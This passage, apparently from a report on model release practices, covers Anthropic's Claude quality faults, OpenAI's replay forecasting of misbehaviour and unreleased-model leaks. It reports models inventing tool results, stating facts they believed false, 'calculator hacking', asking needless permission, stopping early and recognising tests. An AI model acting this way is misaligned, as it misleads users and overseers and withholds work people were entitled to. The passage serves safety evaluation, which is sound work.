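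On 26 August engineers deployed new token-selection code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the *k* most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of them. Those mistakes hardly matter, since the model rarely picks such tokens anyway. With certain model configurations and batch sizes, however, the operation returned completely wrong results and could lose the best token. (A batch is a group of requests that the chips process together.)

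The fault was hard to catch because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Batch sizes also tend to change with traffic, so a test could pass on a lightly loaded machine while the same code failed on a busy one.

Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and rolled back the new code on 4 September. It rolled back the code on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints consistent with the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code as a precaution. They then switched to an exact version of top-k, having found that it was no longer much slower.

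### Why the tests missed these faults

Besides its canary groups, Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers. In its postmortem, it did not give the size of the canary groups or their results. It admitted relying too heavily on "noisy evaluations", whose scores vary so much by chance that a small loss of quality doesn't stand out.

The original routing error would have changed a test score very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluation sends 500 questions through the live service, and Claude normally answers 80% correctly. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, four questions would go to the wrong servers. If accuracy there fell to 60%, the expected loss would be less than one correct answer, while the total commonly varies by about nine by chance. At the peak of 16%, the expected loss would be 16 correct answers, which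 might still be mistaken for chance in a single run. Sticky routing makes such a test even less reliable, because all 500 questions could go to the correct servers.

An evaluation that runs on a separate test server can't detect a routing error, so Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

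InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quoted Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who criticised Anthropic for relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack basic unit tests. A unit test checks one small piece of code against a known correct answer. For top-k, it could supply a list of probabilities and check that the software finds the largest ones, without judging the quality of a whole reply. Hearn's criticism was reasonable, but this bug depended so much on the surrounding operations that a simple unit test could have missed it.

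The privacy rules that slowed the diagnosis applied particularly to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A report sent through Claude Code's `/bug` command or the thumbs-down button in a Claude app could therefore help much more than a Reddit complaint without an example. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating such reports without weakening the privacy rules.

The faults overlapped, which made the complaints even harder to interpret. On 1 September 2025, which fault affected a user depended on the model and where the request was sent.

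| Model and service on 1 September 2025 | Misrouting | Corrupted output | Top-k fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, Anthropic's API | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Sonnet 4, Amazon Bedrock | Yes, but rarely | No | No |
| Opus 4.1, Anthropic's API | No | Ended on 28 August | No known effect |
| Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's API | No | No | Yes |
| Opus 3, Anthropic's API | No | No | Probable |

Two programmers comparing their experiences could honestly disagree about whether Claude had got worse. Engineers could also misread the effect of a fix. After the rollback on 2 September, Sonnet 4 stopped producing stray Thai characters, but misrouting continued, so complaints about the model would have continued too. Anthropic had also failed to connect a sudden rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance.

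By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of bad answers, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. The detailed bug descriptions support this denial for 2025, since an attempt to save money would be unlikely to produce stray characters and lost tokens, but the suspicion was harder to dismiss in 2026.

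### The three changes to Claude Code

Like Codex, Claude Code wraps the model in a "harness", software that supplies instructions, keeps the conversation history and carries out tool calls. Between 4 March and 16 April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to this software that worsened the results of Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The changes did not alter the model weights or affect outside software that called the API directly. Anthropic resolved all three problems by 20 April and published its postmortem on 23 April.

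**Less reasoning by default.** Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with effort set to high, and for some users the model thought for so long that the app appeared frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so on 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the app.

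Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team still defended medium effort on Hacker News as a "sweet spot" for most users. A programmer replied that he had not known about the new default until his results suddenly got worse, and that he had lost perhaps a day of work as a result. On 7 April Anthropic made high effort the default again, and it later set an even higher default for Opus 4.7.

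Anthropic made this change deliberately, and the tests had detected the loss of quality, but they couldn't measure how much users would mind it. Users later told the company that they would rather have the more intelligent setting and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

**Lost reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it edited a file or ran a command. The servers also temporarily cache the work already done on the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. If the user is away long enough, the servers delete this cache and have to process the whole conversation again. In an extreme case Cherny described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one message sent after an hour's break in a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

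On 26 March Anthropic tried to save users' allowances by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was deleted. Claude kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing cached work, which Anthropic believes made users' allowances run out faster.

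The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by staff. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour, so a short test would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the app displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers could therefore miss it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

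Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer more of the surrounding code. Because the test started from a known bug, it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily work.

**Word limits.** Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing. While investigating users' complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and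 Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had good reason to delete the line without waiting for stronger evidence, because the drop appeared with both models and a line is easy to delete from a prompt. However, with enough evaluations, one is likely to show a small drop by chance. InfoQ also reported that a Reddit user had found brevity instructions in the prompt after 20 April. These may have been other lines, since Anthropic had used several methods to make the model less wordy.

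### Complaints from outside

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported that she posted a complaint on GitHub at about the beginning of April, with an analysis that Claude had written. The analysis covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls, and concluded that Claude now tended to edit code before reading enough of it. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reported that, by the analysis's count, Claude's attempts to stop early, avoid responsibility or ask for unnecessary permission had risen from none in early March to about ten a day.

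Some of the analysis was weaker than those numbers suggest. Laurenzo thought the decline had begun in February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped storing the model's visible reasoning in its logs, so Claude could wrongly conclude from them that the model was reasoning less. He added that on 9 February Opus 4.6 had started deciding for itself how long to reason. These objections apply to her estimates of how deeply Claude was reasoning, but they don't explain why it was giving up early more often. Anthropic later confirmed faults that could cause much of the behaviour she described.

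Other outside measurements are harder to use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reported that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had recorded a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That is far more than Anthropic's 3%, but the two figures measure different things. The same article cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests compare models, so they can't be used to assess a fault in the app.

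Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. Nolan reported that Anthropic acknowledged its infrastructure was stretched but attributed the Claude Code problems to the causes in its postmortem. All three changes aimed to reduce the text the model wrote or processed, which would also save Anthropic money. The company cited users' waiting times and allowances as reasons for the first two changes, but saving money could also have been a reason. Its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is hard to reconcile with its March decision on effort, when it knowingly accepted a small loss of capability in return for speed.

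### New release rules

The September 2025 reforms mainly concerned the servers, which were working properly in the spring of 2026. Continuous evaluations of the API would have correctly shown no fault while people using Claude Code were getting worse results. In April Anthropic therefore also changed how it releases the app.

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Engineers must restrict an instruction written for one model to that model. The word limit, added for Opus 4.7's release, had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For any change that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic will use a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a set time in which engineers watch a change before rolling it out further. A soak period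 can help with a bug like the lost reasoning, which appears only after an hour of inactivity, if the people testing the change use the app as customers do.

Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April and set up an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

### How quickly Anthropic found the faults

OpenAI began rolling back its sycophantic GPT-4o update four days after the rollout started. Only one of Anthropic's faults ended as quickly on every model it affected.

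| Fault | Began | First fix or reversal | Days | What led to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | An investigation after user complaints |
| Corrupted output, on Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | The same investigation |
| Top-k fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September, for Haiku 3.5 | 9 or 10 | Anthropic's observations on Haiku, then users' reports on Opus 3 |
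| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | User complaints |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | User complaints |
| Word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Anthropic's evaluations |

Anthropic began investigating sooner in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, the first complaints came in early August, and the company began investigating late that month. In 2026, it was looking into reports by early March, within days of the first change. It still did not find the causes quickly, because the complaints again looked like normal variation and more faults occurred while engineers were investigating.

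Users reported problems in both years, and Anthropic credited them. In its September incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked them for detailed reports that had helped engineers isolate the bugs. In April 2026 it credited people who had used the `/feedback` command or posted reproducible examples. Engineers found the word limit through their own tests, but they ran those tests because users had been complaining for weeks.

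Anthropic was also slower to acknowledge the problem publicly in 2026. In 2025, it posted a notice about Opus 4.1 four days after the fault began. In 2026, according to Nolan, it first implied that nothing was wrong, then defended some of the changes as improvements for users, before admitting the mistakes in its postmortem.

Anthropic fixed a smaller fault in January 2026 much more quickly. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on Hacker News that a problem in the harness had appeared on 26 January and that Anthropic had rolled it back on 28 January. The discussion was about an outside benchmark that ran 50 programming tasks through Claude once a day to look for a decline. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tests, objected that the daily scores were too noisy and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Chance alone can easily move a 50-task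 score by seven percentage points from one day to the next. Running 300 tasks five times reduces the typical error to 1.3 points at most, so a three-point drop would be visible within a few days.

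## Predicting failures from past conversations before release

Most of the faults described so far reached users before the company responsible understood them. OpenAI has since used replay, in which a new model answers stored conversations, to estimate before release how often the model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on data from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

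### How the replay works

Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 while people are using GPT-5.2. Software picks user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation through the chosen message and discards the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.

The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats and conversations from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and Codex. It also left out conversations with attached files, which its software couldn't process. Before the analysis, other software removed account identifiers and information that could identify a person.

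GPT-5.4 then writes its own reply to each message, in an environment that imitates the live service. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and graders count instances of the known kinds. The graders are copies of GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for each behaviour, and they judge only the last reply.

The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. For these, the grader also reads the model's private reasoning, since a false statement is a lie only if the model had information indicating it was false.

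The team uses the share of bad replies as its forecast. After the release, it runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. The team used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. This comparison can't reveal a fault in the graders, because a grader that misses half of all lies will miss them both before and after release. The forecast can therefore look accurate when both rates are too low.

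### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared 60 forecasts with measured rates, covering 20 behaviours in each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much worse, as a selection for GPT-5.4 shows.

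| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
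| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted that this would almost disappear with GPT-5.4, but its rate tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own live service. If the test had imitated the service perfectly, it would have reproduced the live rates, but it didn't for the worst forecasts. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they had generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. With a perfect imitation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

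**Comparison with adversarial prompts.** OpenAI's system cards also report results on "Challenging Prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. Failures are far more common on these prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21% of the relevant prompts, but in only 0.06% of live replies. To forecast live rates from these scores, the team used the three earlier models' results to fit a line for each behaviour between the logarithm of the test score and the logarithm of the live rate.

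When a behaviour's live rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. Three of the 13 cases concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the Challenging Prompts, and the team counted these ties as wrong predictions. Replay predicted the direction correctly in all three, but its extremism rates were so low that each probably reflects only one to three bad replies. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, a much smaller difference.

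**Comparison with no change.** An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The team scored each forecast rate *p* by

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where *N* is the number of live replies and *K* the number of bad ones. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. For GPT-5.4, replay scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, and on only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore most useful when something has changed, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

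The average depended heavily on common behaviours. Replay's error on false facts worsened its average more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking did, because false facts were much more frequent. The team had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this moved replay from slightly better than the no-change forecast on average to slightly worse.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, which it says was before the model's release. It improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The new forecasts clearly beat those from Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006), but the advantage shrank (*p* = 0.047) after the team corrected an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. Williams and colleagues don't treat the corrected result as confirmation, because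 they had already seen the outcomes. The original forecasts, the only ones made before release, had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

**Finding new faults.** Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later replay showed that the auditor would have found it before that release. It is the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, so the auditor has only one known success, with a fairly common fault. The auditor found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's live conversations. If it always catches behaviours that occur at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, but one past success is weak evidence that it always does.

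Models also seldom identify replayed conversations as tests, an advantage over artificial testing because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of live ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For benchmarks and other traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Replaying tasks with tools

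Tool use limits replay, as it does shadow runs, because the stored tool results no longer apply once the new model takes a different action. Letting the unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that OpenAI wants to predict.

The team's solution was to have another model simulate the tools. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. The researchers tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

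That shows the imitation looked realistic to a model, which is not quite the same as predicting failures. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no later measurements to check them against.

OpenAI has continued to use replay. Its system card for GPT-5.5 reports rates of disallowed content in replayed GPT-5.4 conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

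Outsiders can't use OpenAI's stored conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from 100,000 of these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found far larger errors for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in those older chats. An independent auditor could therefore use WildChat to check a chatbot, but would learn much less about a programming assistant.

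### What replay cannot show

As in a shadow run, the developer can't learn how users would have reacted to the new model's answers. For example, the old model may have taken a user's side in a quarrel with her sister, while the new one suggests that the sister may have been partly right. A grader can judge the new reply, but nobody can know whether the user would have reconsidered, argued or closed the app.

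OpenAI could have another model play the user. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its estimates of the share of bad replies, but those estimates don't measure how a long conversation affects a person. A simulated user is also only as good as its designer's knowledge of how people react. This matters most for problems such as delusions and emotional dependence, which can develop over weeks.

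Replaying a conversation causes a related problem, because the old model wrote half of the earlier part. If the old model has agreed with the user nine times, the new model has to write the tenth reply in a conversation it might have led in a different direction. This seems to have mattered little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the conversations would probably diverge more if the models differed more.

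People also ask a model for what they think it can do. Someone who knows that GPT-5.2 can't manage a large programming project won't ask it to, so that request is missing from stored conversations but may arrive on the first day a stronger model is available. New features create the same gap. Before Anthropic lengthened Claude Sonnet 4's context window, for example, it couldn't have stored any Sonnet 4 requests longer than the old limit. The privacy and technical exclusions also leave OpenAI's main study with little information about Enterprise customers or people who attach files.

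Replaying past conversations can also miss faults in the live service. In 2025, Anthropic misrouted requests, a fault that would not have appeared in a replay on separate, correctly configured servers. In 2026, it had a bug that lost the model's reasoning after a conversation had paused for an hour. To catch that bug, a replay would have to reproduce the pause deliberately.

Finally, replay finds only failures that are common enough to occur in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

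### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a test in which none occurs. A model that refuses a prompt once may, by chance, give a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers measured the probability of a dangerous answer, *p*, for each prompt in a small test and used the highest values to predict *p* for the worst prompt in a much larger set. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths to predict the temperature further down.

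The method first converts each probability to a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. For the most dangerous prompts, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. In a set of *n* prompts, the worst should be about as dangerous as the top 1/*n* of all prompts, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

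*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.

(The original paper prints a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from its previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version above.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts and the tenth-worst once in 10,000. A developer who sent each prompt once would almost certainly see no dangerous answer. The worst prompt has a score of about −1.93 and marks the top 1/1,000 of prompts, while the tenth-worst has a score of about −2.22 and marks the top 1/100. A line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 prompts, ln *n* is 11.5 and the formula gives a score of −1.36. This score converts to a probability of *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)) ≈ 0.02, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce a dangerous answer about once in 50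 attempts.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write up to 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. In the worked example, a forecast within a factor of ten means the true probability could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

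These tests were easier than a real release in several ways. The small and large sets came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they fail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly, but a model could give the same information in many other words. Also, 90,000 prompts is a tiny fraction of a day's traffic on a popular service.

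Later researchers have made the probabilities easier to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling the original model. They also found that harmless-looking wording changes could raise the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one version of a question is a poor guide to the risk from others.

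Schwarzer and Niekum found a more serious weakness when they used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, possibly because a large set of prompts contains a rare kind that is missing from the small set and that a line fitted to the ordinary prompts cannot predict. They proposed training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts and by 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

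### How much live testing this can replace

OpenAI can first search for bad replies by replaying past conversations instead of testing a model on live users. If a candidate model invents tool results three times as often as its predecessor, OpenAI can learn this without showing anyone a false result, then fix the model or choose another candidate. Replay might also have caught the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, because the flattery was visible in single replies. But someone would have had to look for flattery, and even in 2026 ordinary flattery was not among the 20 tracked behaviours.

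Replay can't substitute for an A/B test of whether people get more done with a new model, or for a canary deployment that checks the servers. It also depends on earlier live use. The stored conversations come from people who used the previous model, and OpenAI knows how large the prediction errors are only because it measured the same behaviours after release. Extrapolation doesn't replace much live testing either, because a small canary deployment would probably miss the rare failures that extrapolation is used to predict. But it can give a developer a reason to strengthen safeguards before the first such failure.

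The forecasts could make a canary more useful because engineers could compare them with the live rate. Replay predicted fewer than two cases of calculator hacking in 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At the rate OpenAI later measured, a canary of 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases, enough to show that the forecast was wrong while most users were still on the old model.

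## Unreleased models that users could run: o1 in 2024 and GPT-5.5 in 2026

In a canary deployment, the developer decides how many outsiders get the new model. In two access leaks, in November 2024 and April 2026, people outside OpenAI used models that the company had not yet released, apparently because of mistakes in its own settings. OpenAI acknowledged the 2024 leak and briefly explained it. It hasn't explained the 2026 leak, so outsiders can only infer the cause from the company's documentation and source code.

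### The o1 model, November 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, but held back the full version, o1. On Friday 1 November, users found they could reach what seemed to be the full model by changing part of a ChatGPT web address, and they shared the link on X. The trick worked for about two hours according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*, and for a few hours according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 model briefly escapes preview mode* (2024).

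OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it "ran into an issue" while preparing limited outside access to o1 and had since fixed the problem. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model* that the news site Futurism received the same statement. Tom's Guide noted, however, that OpenAI had not confirmed that the model behind the link was the full o1.

Users' experiments make that very likely. o1-preview could not interpret images, but this model described a photograph of a SpaceX launch in detail, spent nearly two minutes working through a visual puzzle, and transcribed a screenshot of a text conversation, including the emojis. One Reddit user said it had processed a large data file that was too long for o1-preview.

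OpenAI did not say what the issue was. The ChatGPT website probably copied the model identifier from the URL into the request, and the servers accepted the request when they should have refused it. One user noticed that the page called the model just "ChatGPT", perhaps because OpenAI had not yet given o1 a menu entry with a display name. The words "limited external access" suggest that OpenAI was opening the model to a chosen group and accidentally let in everyone else who had the link.

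People with the link were using o1 nearly five weeks before OpenAI published the model's system card, its report on safety tests, which Willison (2024) quoted on 5 December. OpenAI may not have finished those tests at the time of the leak. The examples users shared were harmless, but people who had found a dangerous use would have had less reason to post about it.

### The Codex menu, April 2026

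On 22 April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some Codex users had found GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several versions of glacier-alpha in the model menu. OpenAI had not released any of them. According to King of Computer Media's *About to Be Released?* (2026), the news started with a Reddit user, DavidAGMM, who recorded the menu in Codex's command-line version before the names disappeared. He guessed that OpenAI had accidentally deployed its internal test environment to the live service.

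The menu also displayed a short description of each model. GPT-5.5 and oai-2.1 had serious descriptions about programming, and a model called Heisenberg was for life sciences research. Other descriptions read like inside jokes. The newsletter Universe of AI quoted the description of glacier-alpha as "intelligence that moves continents", and arcanine, which shares its name with a fire-breathing dog in Pokémon, was described as having a "legendary appetite for starches". Readers took the mention of starches as a reference to "Spud", a reported codename for GPT-5.5.

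Some users managed to run GPT-5.5 before it disappeared. One developer said it took three minutes to fix a problem that had held them up for four hours. Another had it design a web page, and several people found that it was faster and used fewer tokens than their usual models. These users were excited to have got in, so their impressions are weak evidence of how good the model was, though better evidence that the menu entry worked.

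OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the next day, which confirmed that the name was real. The release doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 wrote the answers people received on 22 April, because a router can send requests for one model name to a different model. But OpenAI had finished GPT-5.5 by then, and nobody has offered a reason for it to use another model for that entry.

The evidence that anyone ran the other models is much weaker. *OpenAI revela GPT-5.5 tras errores, pistas en X y un frenesí*, in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, reported that a configuration error had let people use Arcanine for about 47 minutes that day, and treated this as separate from the Codex menu incident. It gave no source for the figure. If the report is right, the Arcanine incident matters more than the GPT-5.5 leak, because Arcanine may have had no safeguards, while GPT-5.5 was a day from release and its safeguards for Codex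 were presumably ready.

PiunikaWeb described the users who saw the menu as having Pro accounts, ChatGPT's most expensive individual plan. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* (2026) also mentioned "some Pro users", but it credited PiunikaWeb for the story, so it isn't independent confirmation. Universe of AI wrote instead that GPT-5.5 had briefly been the default model for all users, free and paid, and gave no source either.

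A screenshot proves that one person saw GPT-5.5 in the menu, but people whose menus looked normal had little reason to post screenshots. People who watch closely for new models may also be more likely to pay for Pro, so a leak that affected every plan could still have looked like a Pro leak on X. However, the reports describe a small number of developers who picked GPT-5.5 from the menu. If it had become everyone's default, many people would have used it without choosing to. PiunikaWeb's version seems closer to the truth, but the evidence shows only that some users had access and that at least some of them were on Pro.

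### How a model gets into the menu

OpenAI's staff had tried GPT-5.5 in Codex before its release, so the company needed a way to offer it to them but not to customers. The model catalogue has several settings that could help. OpenAI's *Add remote models feature flag*, a December 2025 change to the app's public code, shows an early version of the system. Each catalogue entry has a visibility setting, a priority number and the oldest version of the app that can use the model. The app sorts the entries by priority, highest first, drops any not marked for listing, and makes the first remaining entry the default.

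An invented catalogue shows how much one setting can change.

| Entry | Priority | Correct visibility | Menu with the correct settings | Menu if GPT-5.5 is set to "list" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | Hidden | Absent | First, and the default |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | List | First, and the default | Second |
| glacier-alpha | 5 | Hidden | Absent | Absent |

OpenAI would have good reason to give a new flagship a high priority before launch, because an engineer then only has to change its visibility on launch day. If somebody changes the visibility too early, the app displays the model and also selects it for people who haven't chosen one. This could explain why GPT-5.5 became a default, as Universe of AI reported it did.

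However, the rules were changing quickly. In OpenAI's *clean models manager*, a revision from January 2026, the app put the model with the lowest priority number first. It also used a different rule for new sessions. If a user had signed in with a ChatGPT account, the app chose codex-auto-balanced if the menu listed it, and otherwise gpt-5.2-codex, a name written into the app's code. Under those rules, a stray GPT-5.5 entry could have appeared in the menu without becoming the default for new sessions. OpenAI may have changed the rules again by April, so neither version of the code is enough to establish what users saw that day.

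Because so many names appeared together, a mistake about who should receive the list is also more likely than a wrong visibility setting. Somebody would have had to get that setting wrong separately for GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine, Heisenberg and each version of glacier-alpha. The app sends the user's credentials when it requests the catalogue, so the server can return one list to staff and another to customers. If a rule accidentally put some customers in the staff group, they would receive all the internal names at once, along with descriptions not written for the public.

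DavidAGMM's guess about the test environment would explain the same facts. King of Computer Media later gave a similar explanation as fact, saying that OpenAI's servers had pushed an internal test list to the live service, but it cited nobody at OpenAI. Either mistake could come from a single wrong setting. OpenAI would know from its deployment records which mistake occurred, but the screenshots don't show it.

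The way the app stores its list of models could also explain why only some people saw the names, even among Pro users. In the January code, the app saves the list on the user's computer and reuses it until it expires. An app that had saved a list shortly before the mistake might not have requested another before OpenAI corrected the mistake. People who signed in with an API key, a code that software uses to identify a paying account, didn't receive the server's list and relied on the one built into the app.

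### Hiding a name and refusing a request

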